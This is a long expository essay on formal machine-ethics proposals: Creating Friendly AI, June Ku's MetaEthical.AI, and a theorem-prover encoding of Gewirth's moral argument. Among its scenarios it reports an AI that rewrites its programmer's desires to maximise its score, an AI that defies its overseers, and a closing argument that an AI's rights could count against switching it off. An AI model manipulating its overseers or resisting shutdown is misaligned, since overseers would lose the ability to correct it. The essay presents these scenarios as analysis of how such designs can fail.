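According to Alex_Altair's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of the design, an AI needs this layer once it can conceive of a "philosophical crisis", in which some basic human error invalidates nearly everything the AI has learned. Ordinary correction by the programmers may not help then, because the error could be theirs.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, imagined how a programmer might explain this to an AI called Aileen. The programmer tells Aileen that if its makers are horrified by what it is about to do, it probably has a fault, even if its reasoning looks sound. But their horror doesn't define what is wrong. Selfish programmers might be horrified that their AI had become an altruist and would not make them kings of the world. They would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas programmers who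 had noticed a real fault would not.

Aileen objects that, in such a situation, its basic reasoning would still tell it that it was right, so a warning learned in advance would carry too little weight. The programmer answers that defying programmers who are right may be irreversible, whereas deferring to mistaken ones is probably a recoverable error, since an AI that can see their mistake now will probably still see it later. Aileen accepts this and adds that if programmers start contradicting their earlier advice about how to recognise mistakes, in order to win its agreement, they are more likely to be the ones in the wrong.

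Bill Hibbard, who had his own proposals for safe AI, objected to this layer in *SIAI critique* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, which published the design). He argued that any adequate model of intelligence would already include modelling the world, and hence the process that created the AI. That is true, but Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to use its makers' intentions as a standard for repairing itself. It could know everything about its origins without doing so, just as people know that evolution produced them and few take this as a guide to how they ought to be.

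### Where validity comes from

The third layer relies on what *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* calls the rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." If the programmers' whole philosophy is corrupt, so is everything the machine derived from it. The programmers can't fix this by assuring the machine that they are trustworthy, because their assurances come from the same philosophy. The rule also gives the machine grounds to disregard accidental changes to its values. If radiation flips a bit in its memory and changes one of its values, the machine has no reason to think the new value is right, because the radiation that caused it had no validity.

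Yudkowsky thought the rule enormously powerful but probably fundamentally flawed, because it has no starting point. Any valid belief can be traced back through the programmers, their upbringing and their evolution to a time when the Earth held only simple chemicals and nothing on it was a valid reason for anything. If valid beliefs exist now, something valid must at some point have come from something that wasn't, which the rule forbids. If the rule is applied without exception, it eliminates every value, including whatever made applying it desirable.

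An objective morality, which someone could prove without first assuming any moral claim, would remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be ready for that possibility, but his own answer doesn't depend on it. In what he called *renormalization*, the system as a whole judges each of its parts, and the history that produced it, by all the standards it currently has. He allowed principles to depend on each other in a circle, but he ruled out circular logic, in which a claim's only support is itself. Consider the rule "Requests from people whose surnames begin with P count half, and any rule that says so is correct." Its second clause supports the first, but would support the same rule about Q equally well, so a machine with a prejudice against arbitrariness would reject the rule.

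Circular reasoning is harder to dismiss when the circle is larger. A network might rank people by their ancestry and contain beliefs about honour, loyalty and inherited character that fit the ranking and support each other. No part of it merely repeats itself, and it might survive its own inspection. Yudkowsky wanted to guard against this by having the machine start with a commitment to altruism and a dislike of rationalization, arbitrariness and circular logic. Renormalization could then preserve and extend those values, but nothing in it shows that a machine without them would acquire them. He said he was still "slightly shaky" about where validity begins, and he called it a very tentative conclusion that a machine built this way could handle any moral problem a human could.

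The design's use of "valid" is also circular, because the network of shapers determines what the word covers, and the machine judges that network by whether it is valid.

### Does asking "why?" lead to shared ground?

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the plan to make programmers interchangeable assumes that each further "why?" makes people more likely to justify themselves in terms that hold for their whole audience. A machine that kept asking would therefore move from an individual's standards towards those all humans share. If two people with different moralities each taught an AI, the AIs would resemble each other more than their teachers did. If both teachers also told their AIs to become independent of them, the two AIs would quite probably end up identical.

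Yudkowsky divided each person into three parts: what nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and ideas. He intended the finished network of shapers to rest on the first two. He came closest to describing a procedure in the first of his 2002 messages. In it, the machine discovers that a common human emotion, joy at helping others, played some part in producing a programmer's moral statements. In its model of her, it sets that emotion to average or maximum strength and works out what philosophy would result. If the programmers recognise this as a stronger and more altruistic philosophy, the machine may begin to treat her statements as moral because they are altruistic, so that the importance of altruism no longer depends on her.

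But nothing in the procedure explains why the machine should strengthen that emotion and not others. Anger is also common to humans, as is pleasure at a rival's failure. Yudkowsky replied that when the machine combines everyone, selfish tendencies cancel out because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser. That deals with "I should have more", but not with tendencies that point the same way in many people without favouring whoever has them, such as a wish to see wrongdoers suffer. Deciding whether those belong in the result requires some other standard.

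The surname argument shows a further gap. When asked why, the proposer says that what people want matters, and the respondent says that all people have equal standing. Most of us accept both claims in some form, so a few questions have led to shared ground. But the proposer and respondent still disagree about which claim outweighs the other, and about whether a wish to see other people demoted counts for anything. Shared ground might include both considerations but no agreed ranking.

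Yudkowsky's own example has a similar problem. One child wants all of a candy bar, and another wants to split it evenly. He says that giving the first child three-quarters would not be fair, and that if 95% of humanity regards an even split as fair, the remaining 5% do not affect the outcome. A vote may be a reasonable way to decide, but it is not evidence that the minority's own reasons lead to the majority's view. His later post *By Which It May Be Judged* lists several sources of disagreement about fairness. Some people have false beliefs about the facts, which a machine could correct. Others mean different things by "fair", so they are not disagreeing about one shared thing, and more questions would only make that clearer.

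When a correspondent asked what evidence there was for shared moral characteristics, Yudkowsky cited a chapter by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides on why complex adaptations are almost always shared by a whole species. That is a good reason to expect shared mental machinery, but shared machinery can produce very different results, just as humans share a capacity for language and speak thousands of languages. The bet is about what people say when someone keeps asking them to justify themselves, so researchers could test it by asking. The interviews about Julie and Mark offer it little support, since students under pressure tended to withdraw their reasons rather than find deeper ones. They don't refute it either, because the interviewer was attacking the students' reasons, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would ask what lay behind them.

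Yudkowsky allowed for incomplete success. Without a unique solution, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* sets three requirements for "sufficient" convergence:

1. The solution must converge at least as far as human intuitions already do. Probably 95% of people would agree, for instance, that an AI should not exterminate humanity in order to solve a problem in mathematics.
2. It must be at least as good as anything that a living human would develop, or a human mind copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence. Any remaining doubt about this should be small compared with the risk of a planetary disaster from other technologies.
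3. Whatever remains unsettled must matter very little to any individual compared with the gain that everyone shares, or be too unpredictable for anyone to know whether they would benefit.

These requirements allow some disagreement, and some bad rules might meet them. The proposer's rule could satisfy the third requirement if the AI made everybody, including people called Parker, enormously better off. The machine would then have to reject the rule on its merits.

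### What was missing

The design covers much of the structure of moral argument, including the demand for reasons, universalizability and factual correction (features 1, 3 and 4). Through renormalization, the AI can revise principles in light of case judgements and case judgements in light of principles (feature 5). It can also revise the standards of argument, because it uses shapers to judge other shapers (feature 7). The design treats defeasibility (feature 2) less fully. Reasons have strengths and probabilities, but Yudkowsky doesn't distinguish outweighing a reason from undercutting it. He explains why people phrase moral claims as objective, but not what "deserve" means inside an "if" sentence (feature 6).

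However, these are features of a description that nobody can run. Yudkowsky named a few shapers but gave no full list and no strengths for them. Asked about the shared human characteristics at the bottom of the network, he replied that he had argued in the text that some such set exists, but not for any specific one. There is no algorithm for extracting shapers from a conversation, for deciding when one should overrule another, or for judging the network as a whole. Nobody can carry out the test of deleting step 6 from the surname argument to see whether the conclusion changes, because there is no program to give the argument to.

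The design has no fixed stopping point for justification, because a machine can always look for the cause of a shaper, and then for the cause of that cause. At first the programmers would tell it which causes to accept. Once they trusted its judgement more than their own, it would decide for itself. Yudkowsky expected a young AI's predictions about shapers to be useless, or right only by coincidence. They might stay that way until the AI could improve itself very rapidly, so programmers might be unable to test this part of the design before they had to depend on it.

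In June 2002 Yudkowsky still thought, tentatively, that the design was "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI should be able to recognise as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong with it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the definition of Friendliness with one based on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, but kept the idea that the process should be able to rewrite itself. He now wrote that the hard part was to design a lasting target for a self-modifying AI that would not automatically wipe out the human species. One of his examples was an AI that learns to make humans smile and then fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

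He later disowned the 2001 text. His homepage advised readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum thread about whether the design was still worth reading, contributors reported that he insisted it was obsolete. Several recommended it anyway, one for its many specific suggestions, though another thought it lacked mathematical rigour.

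## MetaEthical.AI: computing what a speaker means by "should"

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes how a machine might trace and repair moral beliefs, but leaves open what the words in those beliefs mean. Programming a meaning for "wrong" or "should" raises two problems that philosophers identified well before such a program existed. One concerns moral words inside longer sentences, and the other, communities that use the same word for different things.

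### Two problems for any definition

Philosophers usually call the embedding problem from feature 6 the *Frege–Geach problem*. Peter Geach, crediting the logician Gottlob Frege, raised it in the 1960s against the view that calling an act wrong only expresses disapproval of it. A common example is "If lying is wrong, getting others to lie is wrong". A person can assert this without condemning anything, as with the "if" sentence about desert.

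One technical repair comes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who treated a moral sentence as a set of pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and a complete system of norms. "These people deserve less" is the set of pairs in which they deserve less by those norms, given those facts, and its negation is the set of all other pairs. "If these people deserve less, their requests should count half" rules out every pair in which they deserve less and their requests should not count half. Adding "they do deserve less" leaves only pairs in which the requests should count half. A program could do this for any finite set of worlds and systems of norms. It would get the logic right, but it would serve the proposer and the respondent equally well, because it doesn't favour any system of norms.

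The obvious alternative is to let "wrong" name a property of actions, and to find out which property by studying how people use the word. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this idea in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called *Moral Twin Earth*. It adapts an older story about a planet with a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry. Visitors from Earth would conclude that the local word "water" means something else, and there would be nothing to argue about. In the moral version, people on Earth apply "right" to whatever produces the most welfare, while people on the other planet apply it to whatever fits certain duties. If the way people use a word determines what it refers to, the two words differ in meaning, so an Earthling who says it is right to kill one patient to save five and a visitor who says it is wrong could both be correct.

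Most people who hear the story think the two really disagree. Some philosophers reply that the two clash over what to do, which doesn't require a shared meaning. Either way, a machine that learned "right" by matching one community's usage might treat another community's objections as a difference in vocabulary.

### Moral functionalism

In the 1990s, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a way to find the property, which they called *moral functionalism*. They define moral words together, by their places in a network of claims. The network starts from what people take for granted about morality: which plain facts make an act unfair, how fairness bears on what one should do, and how judging that one should do something tends to motivate one to do it. People then criticise and revise these claims until further discussion would change nothing. Jackson called the result mature folk morality.

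We can write that theory as one long sentence, M(fair, right, deserve, …), and replace each moral word with a variable to get M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …). "Fair" refers to whatever property replaces x₁ in the one set of properties that makes the whole sentence true.

The network has to be large because a few claims can fit the wrong concepts. Suppose a theory claims only that nobody deserves less because of something they haven't done, and that requests should count for less only if the people making them deserve less. With the moral words removed, these claims describe a status that people can acquire only through their own acts, and a treatment reserved for people with that status. Being liable to a parking fine and having to pay one also fit that description. Ruling them out would take many more claims, including some that connect desert to nonmoral facts.

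This account handles the "if" sentence easily, since "deserve" names the same property wherever it occurs. The proposer and the respondent also disagree about the same thing, as long as their views would mature into the same theory. Jackson thought that moral debate aims at such agreement, and accepted that without it different groups would mean different things. So Moral Twin Earth remains a problem if people don't converge. People can revise the standards of argument as they can other claims (feature 7), but nobody has written down the mature theory or a test for when a theory is mature.

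Using a single variable for each word may also be a mistake. Finlay (2024) argues in *Beyond Normativity* that debates about "ought", "reasons" and "value" are circular because of a four-way ambiguity in all such language. If he is right, a program that gave "ought" one variable would merge several meanings.

### "Right" as a fixed computation

Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), also gave moral words a fixed reference, but he looked for it in the speaker's mind. He started with a flawed design in which an AI scores a future by whether the programmer gets what she wants in it. The score is 20 if she weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 if she strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is hard to obtain and Y is iron atoms, the AI will alter her to strongly want iron, then supply it.

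One reader suggested having the AI pursue what people wanted before it started running. That removes the AI's incentive to alter the programmer, but it may hold her to views she would have given up after a good argument. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that stays fixed and still responds to argument.

Yudkowsky compared two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one works out the sum, while the other works out what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. He thought people are like the first calculator. When they ask what they should do, they are asking a particular question, about how to protect their friends, how everyone can have more fun, and a thousand other things they can't fully list. Moral arguments can change what they value, and even what they count as a moral argument, but these changes come from the question they started with.

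The philosopher Toby Ord asked Yudkowsky about Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Ord wanted to know what she means by "should" before she hears them. Yudkowsky answered that her question already includes her responsiveness to those arguments, and that the ordinary word "should" refers to the view they would lead her to. He approved of changes that come from learning a fact and disapproved of changes that come from a drug. Ord then asked about a person who approves of the self she would become next, when that self would approve of a third self that she would now reject. Yudkowsky called that progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. But moral decline could also happen this way, with each self approving of the next.

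Another difficulty, which Yudkowsky conceded, is that the same person might end up with different values after hearing the same arguments in a different order. The philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases similarly depended on which case came first. His tentative plan was for an AI to consider all the orders together and see how much the results agree.

On this view "should" keeps its meaning inside an "if" clause, because it names the same computation throughout. The view also has feature 7 in principle, since the computation covers changes to what counts as an argument. Whether the proposer and the respondent disagree depends on whether their computations are the same. Yudkowsky granted that argument might not lead everyone to the same values, and Ord and another commenter said this made him a relativist by the usual definition. Yudkowsky also had no method for extracting the question from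 a person. He said an AI would have to look at the person's brain within a framework that somebody else had defined.

### How MetaEthical.AI works

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), June Ku tried to supply that framework. MetaEthical.AI is a program that defines a goal for an AI. It is written in setlX, a language close to the notation of set theory. Ku called it "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a mathematical model of a perfect agent that nobody could build because it needs unlimited computing power. MetaEthical.AI also assumes unlimited computing power, as well as a complete low-level model of the world and the adult human brains in it. An actual AI would have to approximate the result, which the program defines exactly.

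The program takes in the world and the brains as *causal Markov models*, which describe how each physical state leads to the next. It then has to find beliefs and desires in each brain. As Ku explains in an outline from later that year, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, it looks for a *decision algorithm*, a description of the brain in terms of such things as degrees of belief and preferences, together with a translation from brain states into states of that algorithm. The translation must pass a test. Let the brain run for a moment and then translate its state, or translate first and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place:

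translate(next brain state) = next(translate(brain state))

Many descriptions could pass, including useless ones, so Ku's outline adds more criteria. The best algorithm compresses the brain's behaviour into a short description, has coherent probabilities, chooses sensible means to its ends, and explains as much of the brain as possible. These criteria are a form of charity because they favour interpretations on which the person makes sense.

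In the surname argument, this would help distinguish the cause of a verdict from an excuse for it, a problem that *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* left open. Ku's program covers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, including what the proposer would do if she learned at step 6 that the mime figure was false. If she would invent a third reason and keep her proposal, an algorithm in which the proposal depends on mime will fit her brain badly.

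The next step is to assign content to the algorithm's states. Ku (2021), in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, starts from sensory states that refer only to themselves. More complex states combine these through logic and causation, so a brain can refer to something outside itself as "the cause of this and that sensory state". The program assigns this more complex content only where it explains the brain's behaviour better than simpler content does.

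One commenter objected that nobody can tell what a thermostat is for by looking inside it, because its switch could be wired to a heater or to an air conditioner. Ku replied that meaning involves more than what a term picks out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning because an animal could have had one organ without the other. The internal part of meaning is a rule that gives the referent for each way the world might be, and a brain can contain the rule without containing the referent. The commenter then asked whose standards make one explanation better than another, since a being that could predict every atom would not need to explain people by their beliefs and desires. He would want to tell such a being to model him by his own standards for having intentions. In setting the criteria, Ku does choose such standards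 on everyone's behalf.

MetaEthical.AI represents the norms as *higher-order utility functions*. An ordinary utility function ranks outcomes, while a higher-order one ranks ways of valuing or deciding. The proposer might want certain requests to count half, and also want her preferences to rest on reasons she would accept from other people. Ku doesn't stipulate what these standards are, but suspects that in humans they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium.

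To idealise someone's values, Ku first tried to extract these standards and apply them directly, but decided that brains were too messy. The later version simulates every possible continuation of the person. The outline weights each continuation by how well its changes of value satisfied her own higher-order standards, how much it is still her, and how likely it is. A rule for combining preferences then merges the continuations' utility functions. A continuation in which the proposer learns the true figure and drops her proposal because her standards require it would get a high weight, while one in which a blow to the head makes her love everybody would get a low weight, because something other than her standards caused the change.

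A commenter asked how the program could tell a distortion from a genuine value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that did not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. This definition is clear, but it gives those standards a great deal of authority. If the proposer's strongest higher-order standard is never to reconsider her views about surnames, her most heavily weighted continuations will be those in which she never does. Another commenter raised a similar worry about people whose social position makes them want to freeze their moral views. Ku replied that the method follows correct reasoning from people's fundamental norms and avoids such influences. This assumes that the wish to freeze their views is not itself one of those norms.

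Finally, the program translates each person's idealised preferences into preferences about events in the world so that it can compare them. It then looks for a compromise, which Ku's outline likens to a centre of gravity. Two flaws came up in discussion. The first is that a ranking alone doesn't determine whether the AI should prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the best and the worst, and Ku agreed that the rankings would have to cover gambles. The second is that the compromise depends on how one divides up the outcomes.

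For example, suppose four people rank three policies A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. One common way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs they put in opposite orders. By that measure, the ranking closest to everyone's is B, C, A, with a total distance of 16. If B is instead listed as two policies that differ only in a detail nobody cares about, every pair involving B counts twice. The closest ranking becomes A, B, C, with a total of 27 against 28 for B, C, A, although nobody has changed their mind. For the first version, Ku assumed that the correct list of outcomes was given.

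### How much of it anyone could compute

| Step | What Ku specifies | What is missing or out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model the world and brains | The mathematical form of the models | A complete low-level model of everything |
| Find the decision algorithm | The translation test and the criteria for choosing | Responses to all possible inputs, and an exact measure of compression |
| Assign content | Rules that build up from sensory states | A correct list of the things in the world |
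| Idealise | Three weights for continuations | A simulation of every possible continuation |
| Combine people | A compromise between rankings | Rankings of gambles, and a reason to prefer this kind of compromise |

MetaEthical.AI measures compression by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. No program can calculate this in general. Ku would replace it with a finite approximation and thought everything else was computable, given time that grows "super-duper exponentially". About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Nobody can therefore run the surname argument through the program, so any claim about its output, including those above, comes from reading the specification.

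If it ran, the program would output a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the content of human values, and that some values may have no common scale. Both points apply to the respondent's claim at step 4. She gives equal standing as her reason, and may well think that no amount of the proposer's unhappiness could outweigh it. A ranking of outcomes would show that she prefers equality, but not why. The argument would influence how the program idealises her, but would not be part of the resulting utility function.

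The program satisfies feature 6 within one person, because the proposer's "should" refers to what her own standards imply, both in "if" sentences and elsewhere. It does worse between people. Ku expects human standards to overlap but doesn't believe in norms that bind every possible agent, so where the proposer's and the respondent's standards differ, each may be right about her own "should", and then they aren't disagreeing. The compromise doesn't restore the disagreement, because neither of them meant "what a centre of gravity of everyone's preferences would favour".

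Feature 7 holds for individuals too, since their standards can rank other standards. But Ku chose the rule for combining different people's standards, and a utilitarian and a follower of Scanlon would disagree about it. The people whose brains the program examines can't contest the rule within the program. Ku offered the design as a scaffold in which others could replace a component they disagreed with, and hoped eventually for a theory that could correct itself if it began well enough, but neither gives those people a say.

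Other researchers have tried to define the values of a physical system. Oesterheld (2016) used cellular automata, simple grid worlds that run on fixed rules, to ask what the utility function of an arbitrary object would be. *PreDCA*, a summary of a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, describes an AI that looks for the agents that preceded it, picks its likely user from among them and serves that user's utility function. This narrows down whose values count, but a user like the proposer would have no respondent.

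### Would understanding "right" be enough?

This method would be unnecessary if we could simply tell a machine that understood ordinary language to do the right thing. The entry *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives reasons to doubt that this would work, and a commenter there defends the idea. Both the entry and the comment were written before language models could hold a serious moral conversation.

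Arbital's entry mainly warns that a machine built to make predictions tends to learn simple categories. The boundary of "right" follows human values, which are complicated, and it looks simple to people only because they share those values. Suppose that eighteen things matter and only seventeen of them vary in the training examples. The machine cannot learn the eighteenth. For example, if everybody in the examples happened to consent to what was done, it might never learn that consent matters. A machine that then searches for the most "right" action possible will tend to find extreme cases, where the missing item could matter most. The entry also rejects defining "right" as whatever a person would call right after hearing the arguments for it, because a powerful search would find arguments that persuade by manipulation. It allows that a complete predictive model of a human might make it possible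 to learn the boundary from examples and questions.

The commenter found these arguments weak. Learning a language may not involve finding simple categories, and complicated values might only mean that the machine needs proportionally more data. "Do the right thing" also doesn't have to mean scoring every outcome for rightness and maximising the score. People usually have an incomplete set of tentative views, though some are quite firm, such as that one shouldn't violate people's autonomy. A machine could act on views like these without a precise definition of autonomy.

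That last point is the strongest, because a missing eighteenth item is much less dangerous in a machine that isn't searching for extremes. But the commenter offers no design that would keep a capable machine from turning tentative views into a score.

A competent speaker of English has no trouble with feature 6. Feature 7 is harder, because a utilitarian and a follower of Scanlon both know what "right" means but disagree about what is right. A machine could understand the word as well as either of them and still not know which one to follow. It could treat the question as open, as speakers do, but then it wouldn't know what to do when told to "do the right thing".

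Another question is whether a machine's word "right" means what ours does. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, introduce the general problem with the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but none of them explains why the number is about creditworthiness. Its engineers trained the network on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and with other data the same network might have learned to predict people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever argue for *externalism*, the view that content depends on things outside the system, such as this training history, and they want to remove features peculiar to humans from existing versions of the theory. Ku instead derives content from what is inside the system.

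On an externalist view, a machine trained on human moral verdicts might use "right" to refer to what is actually right, even if its internal workings were nothing like a person's. But the same training history is also consistent with the word meaning "what these people would call right". The two meanings differ whenever the people are mistaken, and a machine that used the second could never tell its teachers that they were wrong. The Moral Twin Earth problem also applies, since a machine trained in another community would have a different history and so could mean something else by "right".

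*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI* takes a more relaxed view. It imagines a user telling a superintelligent AI, which tries to do what he intends, to "maximize ethical goodness". The post claims that this would go very well even if the user had no worked-out theory of ethics, provided he already endorsed a broadly democratic one, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and wasn't lying about it. It also considers the worry that unconscious parts of his mind might want to benefit his cronies. The proviso about endorsing a democratic theory matters a great deal, because if the proposer gave the same command, the AI would have to decide whether the goodness she intended includes her low opinion of people whose surnames begin with P.

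## Deontic logic: Gewirth's moral argument in a theorem prover

A machine can work out what follows from sentences containing "ought" without an account of what "ought" refers to. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, gives rules for these inferences. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright founded the modern subject in 1951, and logicians have since proposed many rival systems. Unlike Yudkowsky's design or Ku's program, these systems let a computer check real moral arguments today.

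The standard semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Each world has a set of ideal alternatives, in which everything that ought to happen does happen. "It ought to be that p", written Op, is true when p holds in every ideal alternative. An act is permitted if it happens in at least one of them and forbidden if it happens in none. The standard system also assumes that every world has at least one ideal alternative, so whatever is obligatory is permitted, and Op and O¬p (where ¬ means "not") can't both be true.

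This gets feature 6 right, because "ought" has the same truth condition on its own, after "not" and inside an "if" sentence. But, like Gibbard's pairs of worlds and norms, the semantics favours neither the proposer nor the respondent, because it doesn't determine which worlds are ideal.

### Chisholm's paradox

The standard logic breaks down over a very ordinary kind of moral sentence, which tells people what to do once they have done something wrong. Roderick Chisholm pointed this out in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you promise to help a friend on Friday and will see her on Saturday in any case:

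1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. It ought to be that, if you keep your promise, you do not apologise.
3. If you do not keep your promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You do not keep your promise.

These four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. With k for keeping the promise and a for apologising, the obvious translation is Ok, O(k → ¬a), ¬k → Oa, and ¬k.

Sentence 1 means that you keep your promise in every ideal world. Sentence 2 means that you don't apologise in any ideal world where you keep it, so O¬a is true. But sentences 3 and 4 together imply Oa, which means that you apologise in every ideal world. Since there is at least one ideal world, the four formulas contradict each other.

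Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the sentences redundant. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬k → a), it follows from sentence 1, because no ideal world contains a broken promise, so its "if" part is never true there. "If you break your promise, you ought to burn her house down" would follow too. If sentence 2 becomes k → O¬a, it follows from sentence 4, because this logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first part is false.

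We could instead drop the assumption that there is always an ideal world. Then Oa and O¬a can both be true, but only when there are no ideal worlds. In that case every act is obligatory, because anything is true of all the members of an empty set, so a dilemma about an apology would also make murder obligatory.

### Ranking the worlds

A better repair is to rank worlds from best to worst. "If p, it ought to be that q", written O(q/p), is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. For the promise, the ranking might be:

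| Rank | Promise | Apology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Kept | No |
| 2 | Kept | Yes |
| 3 | Broken | Yes |
| 4 (worst) | Broken | No |

You keep your promise in the best world overall, so sentence 1 is true. In the best world where you keep it, you don't apologise, and in the best world where you break it, you do, so sentences 2 and 3 are true. Sentence 4 means only that we are in one of the bottom two worlds. None of the four sentences follows from the others. If the bottom two worlds changed places, for example, sentence 3 would be false and the others would still be true.

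However, someone who has broken a promise wants to conclude that she ought to apologise, without an "if". An unconditional "ought" depends on the best world overall, where she has nothing to apologise for. José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore use two unconditional operators: *ideally*, she ought to keep her promise and not apologise, but *actually*, once she has decided to break it, she ought to apologise. A conditional obligation yields an actual one when its condition is settled and the person can still either comply or not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since nobody can fulfil both.

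Ranking worlds works less well when duties conflict. If every best world satisfies one duty and violates the other, only the first is an obligation, and the second is not represented at all. If some of the best worlds satisfy only the first duty and others only the second, neither is an obligation. In both cases, whoever ranked the worlds has already dealt with the conflict.

Van der Torre and Tan (2003) keep both conflicting duties without making everything obligatory. In the standard logic, "you ought to visit your father" implies the weaker "you ought to visit your father or rob a bank". Adding the conflicting duty not to visit your father yields a duty to rob a bank. Their logic blocks this inference by allowing obligations to combine only in a first phase and weaken only in a second, so the weakened duty can't be combined with the duty not to visit. The logic still doesn't determine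 whether you should visit your father.

### Gewirth's argument

The philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts themselves unless they accept that every such agent has rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. If he was right, his argument is close to the one Yudkowsky said people wish for, which creates concern for others in a mind that had none. It should work on any machine with purposes. In 2014 András Kornai proposed using the principle as a safety mechanism for artificial general intelligence. A machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would then be logically committed to respecting humans' rights.

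Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can find some of their steps by itself. They followed a summary by Deryck Beyleveld and kept his numbering, which jumps from 5 to 13:

- (1) I act voluntarily for some purpose. (This makes me an agent.)
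- (2) My purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
- (3) I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
- (4) So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
- (5) So I have a right to them, which means that others have a duty not to interfere.
- (13) So every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

Philosophers have mostly been sceptical of Gewirth's argument. Needing something doesn't obviously give me a right to it, and claiming a right for myself doesn't obviously commit me to granting it to you.

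Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to combine several logics to express Gewirth's argument. They took conditional, ideal and actual obligation from Carmo and Jones. Because the argument is in the first person, they also used David Kaplan's logic for words like "I", which evaluates a sentence in a context consisting of a speaker and a world. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. The usual example is "I am here now", which nobody can say falsely, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. This let them state what every agent must accept from its own point of view. They also added "all" and "some" for both individuals and properties.

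Isabelle has none of these logics built in, but its higher-order logic can describe functions and properties as well as individual things. So Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defined each sentence as a function that takes a context and a world and returns true or false. "Necessarily p" then means that p returns true at every world that counts as possible, and Isabelle's existing tools can work with that definition.

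### The premises that were missing

Gewirth's stated premises were not enough for a valid proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added these:

- Being an agent is an essential property, so anyone who is an agent from her own point of view is one from everybody else's.
- If something is possible, and is good for an agent by definition, it ought to be so.
- If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. (This amends Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".)
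- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not actually possible.

The proof from these premises is short. My freedom and well-being are good for me by definition, so I ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, so it ought to be that nobody interferes with them, which is how the encoding defines a right. The commented code, *Theory GewirthArgument*, proves a weaker version, in which each agent must accept "I have this right", and a stronger one, in which each must accept that every agent has it.

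The argument depends mainly on the second added premise. The code describes the obligation in it as instrumental, meaning what someone ought to do given her own aims. But the formula doesn't specify whose aims or whose obligation it is, and it applies to every agent. It therefore implies that whatever is good by definition for anyone ought to come about, whoever is speaking. An egoist would reject that. So could the proposer in the surname argument, who might admit that people whose surnames begin with P need freedom for everything they do and still deny that they ought to have it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller rightly emphasise that the step from "I" to everyone is purely logical, but their premise already covers everyone.

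The premise about interference is also strange, because it implies that if an illness makes my well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assumed a strong form of this premise, because with a weaker one their tools could neither prove the theorem nor find a counterexample.

### What the computer checked

Isabelle can verify the proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. This makes it practically certain that the conclusion follows from the premises, a point philosophers had disputed for decades. But contradictory premises would imply any conclusion, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also ran Nitpick, a program that looks for a small model in which all the premises are true. It found one with two possible worlds and one individual, so the premises are consistent. However, a model with only one individual can't show what the premises imply when two people's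 freedoms conflict.

The check also doesn't connect the symbols to the things they are supposed to represent. In the premises, "freedom and well-being" is something that every agent needs for every purpose and might have or lack. A supply of energy also fits that description, so the same proof gives every agent a right to one. Jackson's moral functionalism faced the same difficulty, since a few claims about desert also fitted parking fines.

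Kornai's proposal has a further problem. If an AI acts for purposes, the theorem also applies to it, so nobody ought to interfere with its freedom. On a natural reading of "freedom", that would count against switching it off.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they are not defending Gewirth. Their proof is useful even to his opponents, who can now see exactly which premises they have to reject.

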